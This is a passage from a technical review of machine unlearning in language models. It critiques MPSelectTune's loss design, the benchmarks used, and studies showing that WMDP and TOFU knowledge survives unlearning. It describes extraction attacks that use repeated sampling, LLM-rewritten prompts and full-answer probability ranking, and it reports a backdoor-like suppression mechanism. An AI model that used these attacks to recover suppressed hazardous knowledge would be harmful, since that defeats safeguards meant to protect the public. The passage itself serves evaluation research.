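- about half by similarity, the rest from the least similar biographies

A separate model measures similarity by turning the texts into vectors and comparing them. When the number of examples is odd, the extra one is a similar one. The four numbers of examples and three rules make twelve prompt types.

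The training objective adds up four losses, each with its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \eta_T L_T + \eta_C L_C + \eta_G L_G + \eta_F L_F$$

The task loss $L_T$ falls as the correct profession becomes more probable. The concept loss $L_C$ falls as the correct gender becomes less probable. $L_G$ is the ordinary next-word prediction loss on the training text, meant to preserve the model's general abilities. The format loss $L_F$ penalises the model for assigning probability to tokens that don't belong at that point in the answer, such as a profession where the gender should be.

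In stage 1, called MPTune, the model trains on all twelve prompt types. The developer then measures how often the model names the correct gender with each type on the training data. In stage 2, the model trains further with the same losses, but only on the type with the highest gender accuracy. The two stages together are called MPSelectTune. Training changes only small matrices added to the model's weights.

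### What the concept loss rewards

Nag and colleagues describe the concept loss as a way to randomise the model's answers about gender. They define it as

$$L_C = 1 - \sigma(L'_C)$$

where $L'_C$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for the correct label and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For one example on which the model gives the correct label probability $p$, the cross-entropy is $-\log p$, so

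$$L_C = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p}} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

This loss is 1/2 when the model is certain of the correct gender, 1/3 when it gives both genders the same probability, and zero when it is certain of the wrong one. A model that has reached chance can therefore still lower its loss by moving towards the wrong answer. With only two labels, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the correct one is $p(1-p)/(1+p)^2$. The slope is largest at $p = 1/3$, so it is still growing as the model passes chance. It approaches zero only as $p$ does, much like the slope in NPO.

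The format loss stops the model from lowering $p$ by shifting probability from both genders to some unrelated word, so nearly everything taken from "Female" has to go to "Male". A model that minimised both losses completely would have 0% accuracy, but because the concept has only two values, anyone who noticed could recover the right gender by reversing the model's answers. A loss with its minimum at chance, such as $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$, would avoid this.

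The reported accuracies rule out wholesale reversal. In the two Llama models, the averages after stage 2 are between 49.8% and 58.3% on all four datasets that have a two-valued concept. The other losses or the short training (one pass through the biographies in each stage) may have kept the model from moving further toward reversal. But the average would also be near 50% if the model answered correctly for half of the professions and incorrectly for the other half. The gender would then be easy to recover from the model's two answers together.

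Nag and colleagues print five examples to illustrate success, but in each one the method they present as better names the wrong gender, for example "Male" for a chiropractor whom the biography calls "she". This gives some reason to check for reversal. The examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often reversal happens, but a model that guessed would have been right about half the time. Reporting gender accuracy separately for each profession would show whether it stays near 50% in all of them.

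Another problem is that the formula averages the cross-entropy over all prompts before applying the sigmoid, which turns $p$ into the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose the model gives the correct gender a probability of 90% with one prompt and 0.01% with another. The geometric mean is under 1%, so the loss is almost zero even though the first prompt still reveals the gender. If the training code averages over each batch in this way, a few reversed answers could keep the loss low while other prompts still reveal the gender. This might be one reason stage 1 leaves such uneven results, though nobody has tested it.

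### Results on biographies

The fullest results are for Llama-2-7B. The average and peak columns refer to gender accuracy over prompt types, where guessing gives about 50%.

| Method | Profession | Gender, average | Gender, peak | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.5% | 93.4% | – | 43.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.8% | 100.0% | – | 42.1% |
| ICUL | 84.4% | 83.6% | 85.6% | 42.1% |
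| SKU | 72.8% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 34.9% |
| MPTune (stage 1) | 99.8% | 61.6% | 72.1% | 42.8% |
| MPSelectTune (both stages) | 99.8% | 55.6% | 62.7% | 42.9% |

After stage 1, gender accuracy ranged from 49.6% with five examples, some similar and some dissimilar, to 72.1% with two examples, one similar and one random. MPTune produced more forgetting than SKU on average but less in the worst case. Stage 2 lowered the peak to 62.7%, which is still well above chance. The average fell by 6 points and the standard deviation across prompt types fell from 5.5 to 4.4 points, so training on one type also reduced gender accuracy on others.

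It is less clear that choosing the worst type caused the improvement. Stage 1 took 4.58 hours on one graphics processor and stage 2 took another 4.48, so MPSelectTune had about twice as much training as MPTune. Nag and colleagues don't report what happens if stage 2 uses all twelve types again, or one type picked at random, so the extra training could explain some or all of the gain.

Each loss was tested by leaving it out. Without the concept loss, gender accuracy was 98.8%, so this loss is responsible for nearly all the forgetting. Without the task loss, profession accuracy fell to 89.5% and gender accuracy rose to 63.4%. Without the format loss, gender accuracy was 71.8%, but the model often wrote something other than a gender in the second position. The correct gender was evidently still more probable than the other allowed word.

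Profession accuracy is probably near-perfect because the task is easy. The sample biographies often name the profession outright, and one describes its subject as "an interior designer by education". A model can copy the profession from the text without relying on gender, so these biographies are a weak test of whether unlearning removes gender from harder judgements about people.

### The baselines

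*In-Context Unlearning* (2023), or ICUL, one of the two main competitors, leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the prompt. According to *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024), the developer gives the wrong label to an example the model should forget, then adds correctly labeled examples before asking the new question. This suits developers who can use a model only through its public interface, but the knowledge stays in the weights. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that ICUL makes the model give incorrect outputs rather than truly forget. The same objection applies to MPSelectTune wherever it reverses a label.

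ICUL may also have had a harder starting point. On the biographies, its MMLU score equals that of the ordinary fine-tuned model in all three model families, so Nag and colleagues probably applied ICUL to that model, which had learned to name the gender almost perfectly.

*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) introduced SKU to reduce harmful replies. SKU first trains a copy of the model to be better at the unwanted behaviour, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. On the biographies, it lowered gender accuracy substantially, but it also lowered profession accuracy by 17 points.

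Nag and colleagues also report that their method, MPSelectTune, often outperforms the older vector-based methods. They give RLACE on BERT vectors a gender accuracy of 65.9% and a profession accuracy of 61.2%, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues had reported 52.5% and 78.9% for the same model and the same kind of biographies. Different data or settings could explain the gap, but RLACE's original gender score is lower than any that MPSelectTune achieved on biographies. It also comes from a stricter test, a classifier trained after the erasure, while MPSelectTune's scores come from a fixed set of prompts.

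A measure called the spuriousness score is meant to show whether a model uses gender to predict the profession. It compares two accuracies on people who don't fit the stereotype, such as male nurses. One is the model's accuracy with the usual solved examples, and the other is the accuracy of a "clean" version whose solved examples all show one gender:

$$\max_i \left|1 - \frac{Acc_f}{Acc_{c_i}}\right|$$

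On Llama-2, the score fell from 0.132 to 0.011. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.019, even though the fine-tuned model could identify the gender almost every time. The clean accuracies are identical for every method, so the score mostly reflects how well each method predicts professions. SKU gets a bad score of 0.302 because its accuracy on this group is 70%, and its overall accuracy is only 3 points higher. A more direct test would swap the pronouns and names in a biography and count how often the predicted profession changes.

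### Other attributes and models

The same pattern appears on two other datasets about gender, RT-Gender and ToxicBias. In RT-Gender, the model predicts the sentiment of a social media exchange, and in ToxicBias, it predicts whether a comment is toxic. In Adult Census, the model predicts income and the concept is race. The table gives average concept accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Original | MPTune | MPSelectTune |
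|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, RT-Gender | 71.3% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Llama-2, ToxicBias | 82.3% | 60.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama-2, Adult Census | 57.6% | 58.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1, biographies | 96.3% | 59.4% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1, RT-Gender | 75.4% | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1, ToxicBias | 83.4% | 64.1% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1, Adult Census | 59.4% | 59.2% | 56.9% |
| Mistral, biographies | 91.9% | 63.8% | 61.1% |
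| Mistral, RT-Gender | 72.8% | 55.7% | 52.4% |

Adult Census shows almost no forgetting because the original models could hardly predict race. Llama-2 scored the same before and after MPSelectTune. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy at predicting race to 71.2%, so MPSelectTune kept the model from learning to predict race while it learned to predict income, which is useful but isn't unlearning.

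### Hazardous biology

The appendix reports results for the pairs of general science and WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%. Llama-2 scored only 19.7% on the WMDP questions before unlearning, so its results can't be used to measure forgetting. Its MMLU score fell from 43.9% to 24.3%, about chance level, although Nag and colleagues describe MMLU accuracy as stable for all models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data caused nearly the same drop, so the concept loss probably didn't cause it.

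The results for Llama-3.1 are much better. WMDP accuracy fell from 61.3% to 31.8% after stage 1 and to 29.9% after stage 2, while accuracy on the science questions rose from 68.4% to 75.4% and MMLU fell by less than a point. The model's advantage over guessing on WMDP shrank to about 13% of its original size. ELM reduced WMDP accuracy to 32.2%. On Mistral, WMDP accuracy fell only from 35.3% to 30.3%, leaving about half of an already small advantage over guessing.

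These figures are averages over the prompt types. Nobody has reported whether irrelevant text before the question brings the knowledge back, as it did with ELM.

It is also unclear what the model learned to suppress. The training and test sets contain different pairs of questions. If they also have no individual WMDP question in common, most test questions concern facts that the training questions didn't cover, and deleting individual facts can't explain the drop. The model may have suppressed the whole topic, or learned to avoid the correct letter for whichever question comes second. Putting the WMDP question first, or asking it alone, would distinguish these possibilities.

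### Whether the concept is gone

Nag and colleagues argue that if training on the worst prompt type also lowers concept accuracy on the others, the model is really unlearning the concept. To test this further, they trained Llama-2 on six of the twelve prompt types and tested it on the other six. Average gender accuracy on the unseen types was 58.0% for MPTune and 56.3% for MPSelectTune, compared with 70.5% for SKU and 76.5% for ICUL. The forgetting therefore carried over to unseen types, and stage 1 alone produced most of it.

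But the unseen types closely resemble the ones used in training. They use the same instruction, require the same two answers in the same order, and include two to five examples from the same pool. A model that had learned only to get the second word of this template wrong would pass. A harder test would require only the gender, put it before the profession, leave out the solved examples, or have the model write the next sentence of the biography and check which pronoun it uses.

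The continuation test seems especially likely to reveal gender, because one of the training losses rewards the model for using it. Next-word prediction on the biographies trains the model to continue a sentence about Julie with "she" and one about Michael with "he", which requires keeping track of gender. The concept loss penalises the model for naming the gender in the answer. The easiest way to satisfy both losses is to keep the information but leave it out of the answer.

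No unlearning method could stop a model from recognizing gender in a biography full of pronouns without damaging its grasp of English. At most, a developer can reasonably expect the model not to use gender when predicting other things. A model's failure to name the gender when asked is only indirect evidence of this, because getting the label right or wrong doesn't determine whether the model uses gender in its other answers.

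The worst type is also a much weaker opponent than the classifier in RLACE. RLACE keeps updating its classifier as the projection changes, while MPSelectTune picks one type after stage 1 and keeps it, so another type can become the worst during stage 2. The developer could repeat the measurement every few hundred steps and switch whenever a different type became the worst. Nag and colleagues suggest selecting prompts dynamically as future work, but the opponent would still be limited to the types on the list. An evaluator should also train a new classifier on the finished model's hidden states, because a new classifier could recover gender from the BERT model even after an earlier one could not. Nag and colleagues don't report such a test.

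### Teaching or eliciting

Solved examples also make high concept accuracy hard to interpret. They might elicit knowledge the unlearned model still has, or teach it something it had lost. Each example in these prompts pairs a biography with the correct gender, so a model that no longer connected "she" with the label "Female" could relearn the connection from the prompt.

This matters less for stored facts, because five solved law questions can't teach a model virology. For an attribute in the text, the model only needs to learn from the examples which label goes with which cue.

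Studies of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, suggest that this can happen. They give the model examples with reversed labels and check whether its answers are reversed too. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that reversed labels lowered the accuracy of large models on many tasks but not that of small ones, which kept answering from their training. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), models trained to follow instructions mostly failed to adopt reversed labels, and extra training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored some of that ability. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks. Whether a given 7-billion-parameter model learns from its examples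 therefore needs to be tested.

In the biography results after stage 1, the prompt type with the highest accuracy had two examples and the one with the lowest had five. This hints that the examples weren't teaching the model the labels. If they were, more examples should have helped, because two randomly chosen people have the same gender about half the time, and a prompt with only one gender doesn't show the contrast between the labels. But this comparison covers only two of the twelve prompt types, which also differ in how their examples were chosen. A model might also copy the label of the most similar biography, which would look like knowledge whenever similar biographies tend to share a gender.

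A control experiment could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the example biographies fixed and changing only their gender labels. The table shows the gender accuracy expected under each explanation. When the labels are arbitrary symbols, such as K for women and T for men, an answer counts as correct if it follows the code used in the prompt.

| Labels in the examples | Examples elicit knowledge | Examples teach labels | Model contradicts its examples |
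|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Above 50% | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Random | Above 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reversed | Above 50% | Below 50% | Above 50% |
| Arbitrary symbols | About 50% | Above 50% | Below 50% |

The last column is necessary because MPSelectTune trains on prompts that contain correctly labelled examples, and its concept loss rewards a wrong answer after them. The model could therefore learn to give answers that contradict the examples. It would then appear to have unlearned the concept when the labels are correct, but would still answer correctly when they are reversed.

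Each prompt should contain as many examples of women as of men, and neither group should resemble the test biography more than the other, so that copying gives no advantage. The evaluator should also run the original model on every version to see how readily it learns new labels, and should add a prompt with no examples. Real models will probably show a mixture of these patterns. If so, the difference between results with correct and random labels estimates how much the model learned from the examples.

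Success with arbitrary symbols would be evidence against the claim that unlearning removed the concept, even though the examples in the prompt count as teaching. A few examples can teach a model that K stands for women, but they are unlikely to teach it from nothing to recognise a woman by her first name in one biography and by a pronoun in the next. A model that learned the code this quickly would still be detecting gender, and the unlearning would have affected little more than the words "Male" and "Female".

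## Repeated sampling and questions revised after each answer

The tests described so far use a fixed list of prompts and usually collect one answer to each. But a user can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times, or reword it after each reply. Both approaches make an unlearned model more likely to output information it has retained, but also more likely to produce a correct answer by chance.

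### Many answers to one question

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so an answer that greedy decoding never shows can still turn up now and then. *Leak@k* proposes a measure of this risk. If $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the correct answer appears in the $j$-th sampled reply, then

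$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

This is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ replies. If every reply either leaks the answer or doesn't, it is the probability of at least one leak. A model that leaks in 3% of its replies to a question will probably pass a test that takes one reply, but over 100 independent replies the probability of a leak is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

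An evaluator could generate exactly $k$ replies and take the highest score, but the result would be noisy. The paper's estimator uses a larger number of replies, $n$ (200 in its experiments), and averages over every possible group of $k$ among them. If $c$ of the $n$ replies leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-c-i}{n-i}$$

The product is the share of groups with no leaking reply. For scores between 0 and 1, the estimator counts the replies that reach a given threshold, applies the same formula and averages the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If 6 of 200 replies leak, the estimate for $k = 100$ is 98.6%, which is higher than 95%. Another run of the same model might produce only 3 leaks and an estimate of 88%, but over many runs the estimates average to the true value.

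The average leak rate alone doesn't determine leak@k. If every question leaks in 3% of replies, about 95% of the questions will leak at least once in 100 replies. If 3% of the questions leak every time and the rest never do, only 3% will leak, however many replies are sampled.

An average can also hide large changes. Under greedy decoding, one unlearned model leaked the answers to 19% of the questions in TOFU's forget set. With random sampling, an average of 20.5% of its replies leaked the answer. The rate rose from 0% to 10.7% on questions whose answers had not leaked under greedy decoding and fell from 100% to 62.4% on the rest, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

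### How often a retrained model gives the same answers

For the main TOFU experiment, the researchers made Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 of the invented authors, who are covered by 400 questions. A separate model judged whether each reply entailed the correct answer. The table gives leak@k for several unlearning methods and for a retrained reference model. NPO+ENT adds a penalty that makes the model's output less varied, and BLUR-NPO ranks the forget and retain objectives instead of adding them. The last two columns show $r$, the share of the original model's advantage over the retrained model that remains after unlearning.

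| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies | r, 1 reply | r, 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% | 77% | 81% |
| NPO+ENT | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% | 65% | 54% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% | 31% | 47% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% | 0% | 0% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% | below 0 | below 0 |
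| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% | below 0 | below 0 |

The retrained model's training data excluded the forgotten authors, yet its leak@128 was 62%. Some of the answers are easy to guess, since an author's gender has few likely values and a name can suggest a birthplace. The judge may also have accepted some wrong answers.

*Leak@k* concludes that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The evidence for this is strong for gradient difference. NPO's rise from 21% to 75% overstates the case against it, because the retrained model's score also rose, from 17% to 62%. Still, after 128 replies, NPO left about half of the original model's advantage over the retrained model. BLUR-NPO scored below the retrained model throughout, so its rising curve does not show that it forgot less than retraining would have.

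RULE, the paper's own method, samples 20 replies to each forget-set question, adds the leaking replies to the forget set and trains the model again, for three rounds. A model that lacked the facts would guess the right answers far more often than RULE's model does, so RULE seems to have taught the model to avoid them. If the model names other genres for an author but never the correct one, the omission is a clue to the correct genre.

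RULE also trained on the test questions. On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and books, the training and test questions didn't overlap, and RULE's advantage nearly vanished. Starting from a model already unlearned with BLUR-NPO, RULE reduced leak@16 on the news articles only from 54% to 50%.

Other methods also leaked heavily on the news test. NPO lowered the score for a single reply from 38% to 23%, but its score over 128 replies was 94%, compared with 97% for the original model. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for methods to differ. In the printed examples, the retrained model also gives some of the "forgotten" answers, such as the 100 gigabytes of data that hackers stole from a Russian weapons maker. It could have guessed a round number or learned the figure from a related article in the retain set. Heavy leakage isn't inevitable, since the highest leak@128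 on the books for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, was only 16%.

One example from the news test suggests how leaks happen. The correct answer was £45.50, the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. In the leaking replies, the token "4" had a probability of only 18% after the pound sign, but later tokens had probabilities of 64% and 86%. Unlearning had made the start of the answer less likely, but not the rest. The model could predict some of the rest without remembering the article, though, because many prices end in ".50".

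Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p restricts the model to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. At a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more replies, even at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities. A company that controls its chatbot's settings could therefore limit this kind of leak, but anyone who can download the model can choose their own settings.

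On WMDP, the model unlearned with RMU leaked more as the number of sampled replies grew, but the model unlearned with NPO did not. The NPO model often wrote placeholders or nonsense, which can't leak much no matter how many replies are sampled.

### Rewriting the question after each reply

Repeated sampling leaves the question unchanged, whereas *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to rewrite it. The unlearned model answers many versions, and a judge scores how much of the correct answer each reply reveals. The second model then revises the versions that revealed the most, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. The next table shows the share of 400 TOFU questions on which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model leaked at least once.

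| Method | One reply to the original question | 1,000 samples | Revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 45.25% | 60.00% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| Refusal tuning | 0.50% | 3.25% | 22.00% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.50% |
| Gradient difference | 0.00% | 1.75% | 8.25% |

Revision found more leaks than sampling for every method, but it also used four times as many tries. For SimNPO, doubling the samples from 500 to 1,000 added 4 points, so extra tries might explain part of its increase to 60%. They are less likely to explain the increase for RMU, where the same doubling added only half a point.

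The rewriting model also receives the correct answer, so it can work hints into the question. These tables include no retrained model, so they don't show how often such hints alone would be enough to produce the correct answer. If the judge wrongly accepted one reply in 10,000, 4,220 tries would produce a false leak on about a third of the questions. The low figure for gradient difference suggests that false leaks were rarer than this, at least for that model's replies.

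On 100 WMDP biology questions, the leak rate after refusal tuning rose from 32% to 93%. The higher rate is weak evidence that the knowledge survived, because a search through thousands of wordings will often produce the correct letter by chance when there are only four options.

### High forget quality and high leak rates

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst adapted this approach to compare it with TOFU's standard measure. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU and applied six unlearning methods to it. NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO change the model's weights. AltPO does this by training the model to prefer a plausible alternative answer. ICUL and SPUL leave the weights unchanged, and SPUL adds a few trained vectors to the input.

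For the attack, a second model rewrote 40 questions about two authors in eight styles, such as role play, and tried again when a version failed. A fine-tuned judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Leak rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
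| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not attacked |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not attacked |

The near-perfect forget quality and the highest leak rate come from different models. SimNPO had the forget quality of 0.999, while RMU had the leak rate of 84.3% and the lowest forget quality of the four attacked methods. The three methods that scored above 0.9 on forget quality had leak rates between 73% and 75%.

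Forget quality is a p-value, so a score of 0.999 doesn't mean that the model forgot 99.9% of the material. With only 40 questions, the test can miss a large difference between the unlearned and retrained models. NPO's score of 0.919 corresponds to a gap of 12.5 percentage points between the two models' cumulative distributions of truth ratios.

Gupta and colleagues left the prompt-based methods, ICUL and SPUL, out of the attack, reporting that both collapse as the forget set grows. But a p-value shrinks as the number of questions rises, even if the difference stays the same. SPUL's p-value of 0.266 on 40 questions corresponds to a gap of 22.5 points, and its 0.001 on 400 questions to a gap of about 14. The larger test may have detected a difference that the smaller one couldn't. A clearer problem is SPUL's general usefulness, where it scored about 0.23, compared with roughly 0.5 for the methods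 that change the weights. How either method would hold up under attack is unknown.

### What counts as a leak

Gupta and colleagues support their judge by showing that its scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L ($r = 0.924$). This correlation is doubtful evidence for the judge, because a false answer can score high on ROUGE-L by sharing most of its words with the true one. In an example from *Leak@k*, a reply that named the wrong genre for an invented author still scored 0.8.

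The judge made the same kind of mistake. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the judge was right about seven. It gave 0.739 to a reply that listed an author's parents' jobs as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer, but only 0.629 to another model's word-for-word correct answer. It also missed a correct answer that scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies can't show how often such errors occur or whether they raise the overall leak rate.

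Even a correct reply may be a guess. The study gives the example of SimNPO's model naming Kuwait City, Kuwait, as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model that had never read about this author could guess from his name. Other replies are much stronger evidence. NPO's model reproduced a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, and AltPO's model reproduced one about another author's literary prize. No hint in the printed prompts would account for either sentence, so both models had retained some of the text they were meant to forget.

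How much knowledge survived in general depends on what a retrained model would score under the same attack, which Gupta and colleagues don't report. If it scored 20%, SimNPO's model would have kept about 81% of the original model's advantage over it. That share would fall to 53% if the retrained model scored 60%, and to 27% if it scored 70%. The retrained model in the leak@k experiment reached 62% after 128 replies, but it was smaller and its replies were scored by a different judge, so we can't use that result to determine the right baseline here.

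The 87.5% figure for no unlearning is also slightly ambiguous. The study attributes it to the "unprotected base model", which presumably means the model after it was trained on TOFU. Elsewhere, however, "base model" refers to Llama before that training. If it has that meaning here, 87.5% would be the rate for a model that had never seen TOFU's fictitious authors.

Even without a floor, the results show that unlearning lowered the leak rate by only 3 to 15 points. Either the methods left most of the knowledge in place, or most of the original leak rate came from guesses and lenient scoring. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because all four were tested with the same questions and judge. RMU leaked more than the others, while the gaps between NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are too small to be meaningful with 40 questions.

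The effect of the prompts' strategic wording is also unclear. A style called "direct", which essentially asks only for a factual answer, had leak rates of 78–83%, about as high as most other styles. The contrast with forget quality may therefore come more from the change of measure than from the attack. Using the same judge on replies to the original questions would show how much each contributed. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) nevertheless credits changed questions and strategic prompts with revealing the gap.

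When the researchers asked the questions in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks, but this rate may be low because the test used ROUGE-L instead of the judge. If a model replied in Japanese and the reference answer was in English, even a correct reply would score close to zero. The leak rates fit this explanation, at 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

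Running the same attack on a retrained model would resolve most of these doubts, and the researchers already needed such a model's scores to calculate forget quality.

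## What probabilities and neurons show about knowledge that seems gone

Prompts can show that an unlearned model still has some knowledge, but they can't show that the knowledge is gone, because an untried prompt might still recover it. With ELM, for example, translated prompts recovered little, but adding irrelevant text recovered a lot. Evidence from inside the model can help show whether the knowledge remains. If the model still works out the right answer but something keeps it from reaching the output, a prompt in another format may recover it. If the model no longer has what it needs to work out the answer, a new format can only help by supplying hints.

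The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of forgetting. At the first, behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answers under standard prompts but may still hold them. The survey places most gradient-based methods here. At the second, the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. At the third, true forgetting, even someone who can inspect and change the weights can't recover the knowledge. This is a stricter standard than robustness across prompt formats, because knowledge that no prompt can draw out may still be in the model.

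### Ranking the full answers

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP's cybersecurity material. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). On the standard multiple-choice test, accuracy fell towards chance. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), says some models came close to 25%. Shone and Dunlap then removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer had the highest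 probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

The figure counts models that passed a halfway mark, so it doesn't show how much knowledge each one retained. A model that ranked the right answer first on 51% of those questions counts the same as one that did so on 95%. Infobae points out that the study also didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

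These results do not really conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that written answers and answer probabilities agreed closely. Jang and colleagues compared written letters with the probabilities of letters, so both measures required the model to choose a letter. A model that has lost this ability would do badly on both and could still rank the full answers correctly. The two studies also tested different subjects, biology and cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues had already seen a similar split. Their circuit-broken models did worse than filtered ones on multiple choice but better when the options' full text was scored.

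### Disruption when the model detects the topic

Shone and Dunlap wanted to know how unlearning lowers the scores, so they compared individual neurons before and after it. A neuron here is a small unit that responds to the text so far and adds a fixed vector to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state before the layer's neurons act, $a_i(x)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the text $x$, and $w_i$ is the vector it adds. A neuron that responds 50 times as strongly as before adds a vector 50 times as long, which can outweigh the rest of the hidden state.

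Something similar happens in the models that do best on the standard test. Infobae reports that certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text after unlearning but stay weak on other text. Their output acts as noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that only a particular kind of input triggers.

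The press reports don't list the methods that work this way. RMU is a likely candidate, because its training objective disrupts the model's hidden states on hazardous text and preserves them on ordinary text.

If the topic triggers the disruption, changing the format shouldn't help the model answer much better as long as the topic stays recognisable. For example, an open question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a multiple-choice item about the same piece of malware all mention malware. Adding harmless text before the question shouldn't help either, and it didn't for RMU when *RA²* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP questions with and without a harmless prefix from MMLU.

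| Zephyr-7B | Original model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, question alone | 63.7% | 27.3% |
| Biology, after the prefix | 62.3% | 27.7% |
| Cybersecurity, question alone | 44.0% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity, after the prefix | 40.7% | 27.7% |

The same explanation predicts that an unlearned model will fail to answer harmless questions when hazardous material surrounds them. *RA²* gives an example of a question about which blood cells carry oxygen, placed in a biosecurity context. The original model answers correctly, while the RMU model begins a sentence about some people involved in accidents in 2019. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

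Experiments so far give little support to the prediction that a prompt can get past the disruption by keeping the model from recognising the topic. Doshi and Stickland tried replacing technical terms and simplifying the vocabulary, but RMU's scores barely changed once invalid answers were scored as guesses. The models may recognise the topic from more than a few telltale words. A prompt that hid the topic completely might also leave out what the model needs to answer the question.

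### Suppression in the last layers

According to both press reports, a model unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR instead seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in layers near the end. 凤凰网 adds that neurons that already responded to all kinds of text now respond 3 to 50 times more strongly, and hundreds of times more strongly after TAR. The damage therefore also affects ordinary text.

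A block near the output may depend on which tokens the model is about to produce. If so, asking for the answer in another form might get around it, but rewording the question won't, since the model still has to produce the same letter. Two earlier results fit this explanation. In Jang and colleagues' tests, TAR and gradient difference stayed near chance however the question was worded. In ORT, gradient ascent and NPO had much less effect on Llama3 when it spelled its answers out letter by letter. An evaluator who tries only new wordings with these methods could therefore miss knowledge that a different answer format would reveal.

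Late suppression could also explain why repeated sampling recovered so many of TOFU's facts after NPO. If the answer reaches the last layers and loses only some of its probability there, it will still appear in some samples. But repeated sampling doesn't always recover facts, because general damage can make a model write nonsense in every format, as the NPO model in *Leak@k* did on WMDP.

| | Disruption by topic | Late suppression |
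|---|---|---|
| Methods | Probably RMU | Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, TAR |
| Neurons that change most | Respond 20–100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text | Respond 3–50 times more strongly to all text (TAR: hundreds) |
| Should have little effect | New question forms and harmless prefixes | New wordings that call for the same answer tokens |
| More likely to bring answers back | Prompts in which the model misses the topic | Answers in different tokens, repeated sampling |

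The last two rows are predictions based on the mechanisms. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons and answer probabilities, and the press reports mention no test of different prompt formats.

Full-answer ranking complicates the first mechanism. A cybersecurity question still mentions cybersecurity without the answer options, so it should trigger the disruption. If the disruption wiped out all useful computation, the models would rank the answers at random. Either most of the 14 models use late suppression, or the noise harms the choice of a letter more than the link between a question and its answer. Choosing a letter requires comparing four options and matching the best one to its label, and noise could interfere with either step.

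### Why the standard test favours a topic detector

WMDP's design may encourage the first mechanism. Developers train on a set of forget texts, but the search in *SHRED* suggests that many of the cybersecurity questions cover facts missing from those texts. A method that removed exactly what was in the texts would get a mediocre score because the model could still answer many of the other questions, whereas teaching the model to fail whenever it read about cybersecurity would bring the score near chance.

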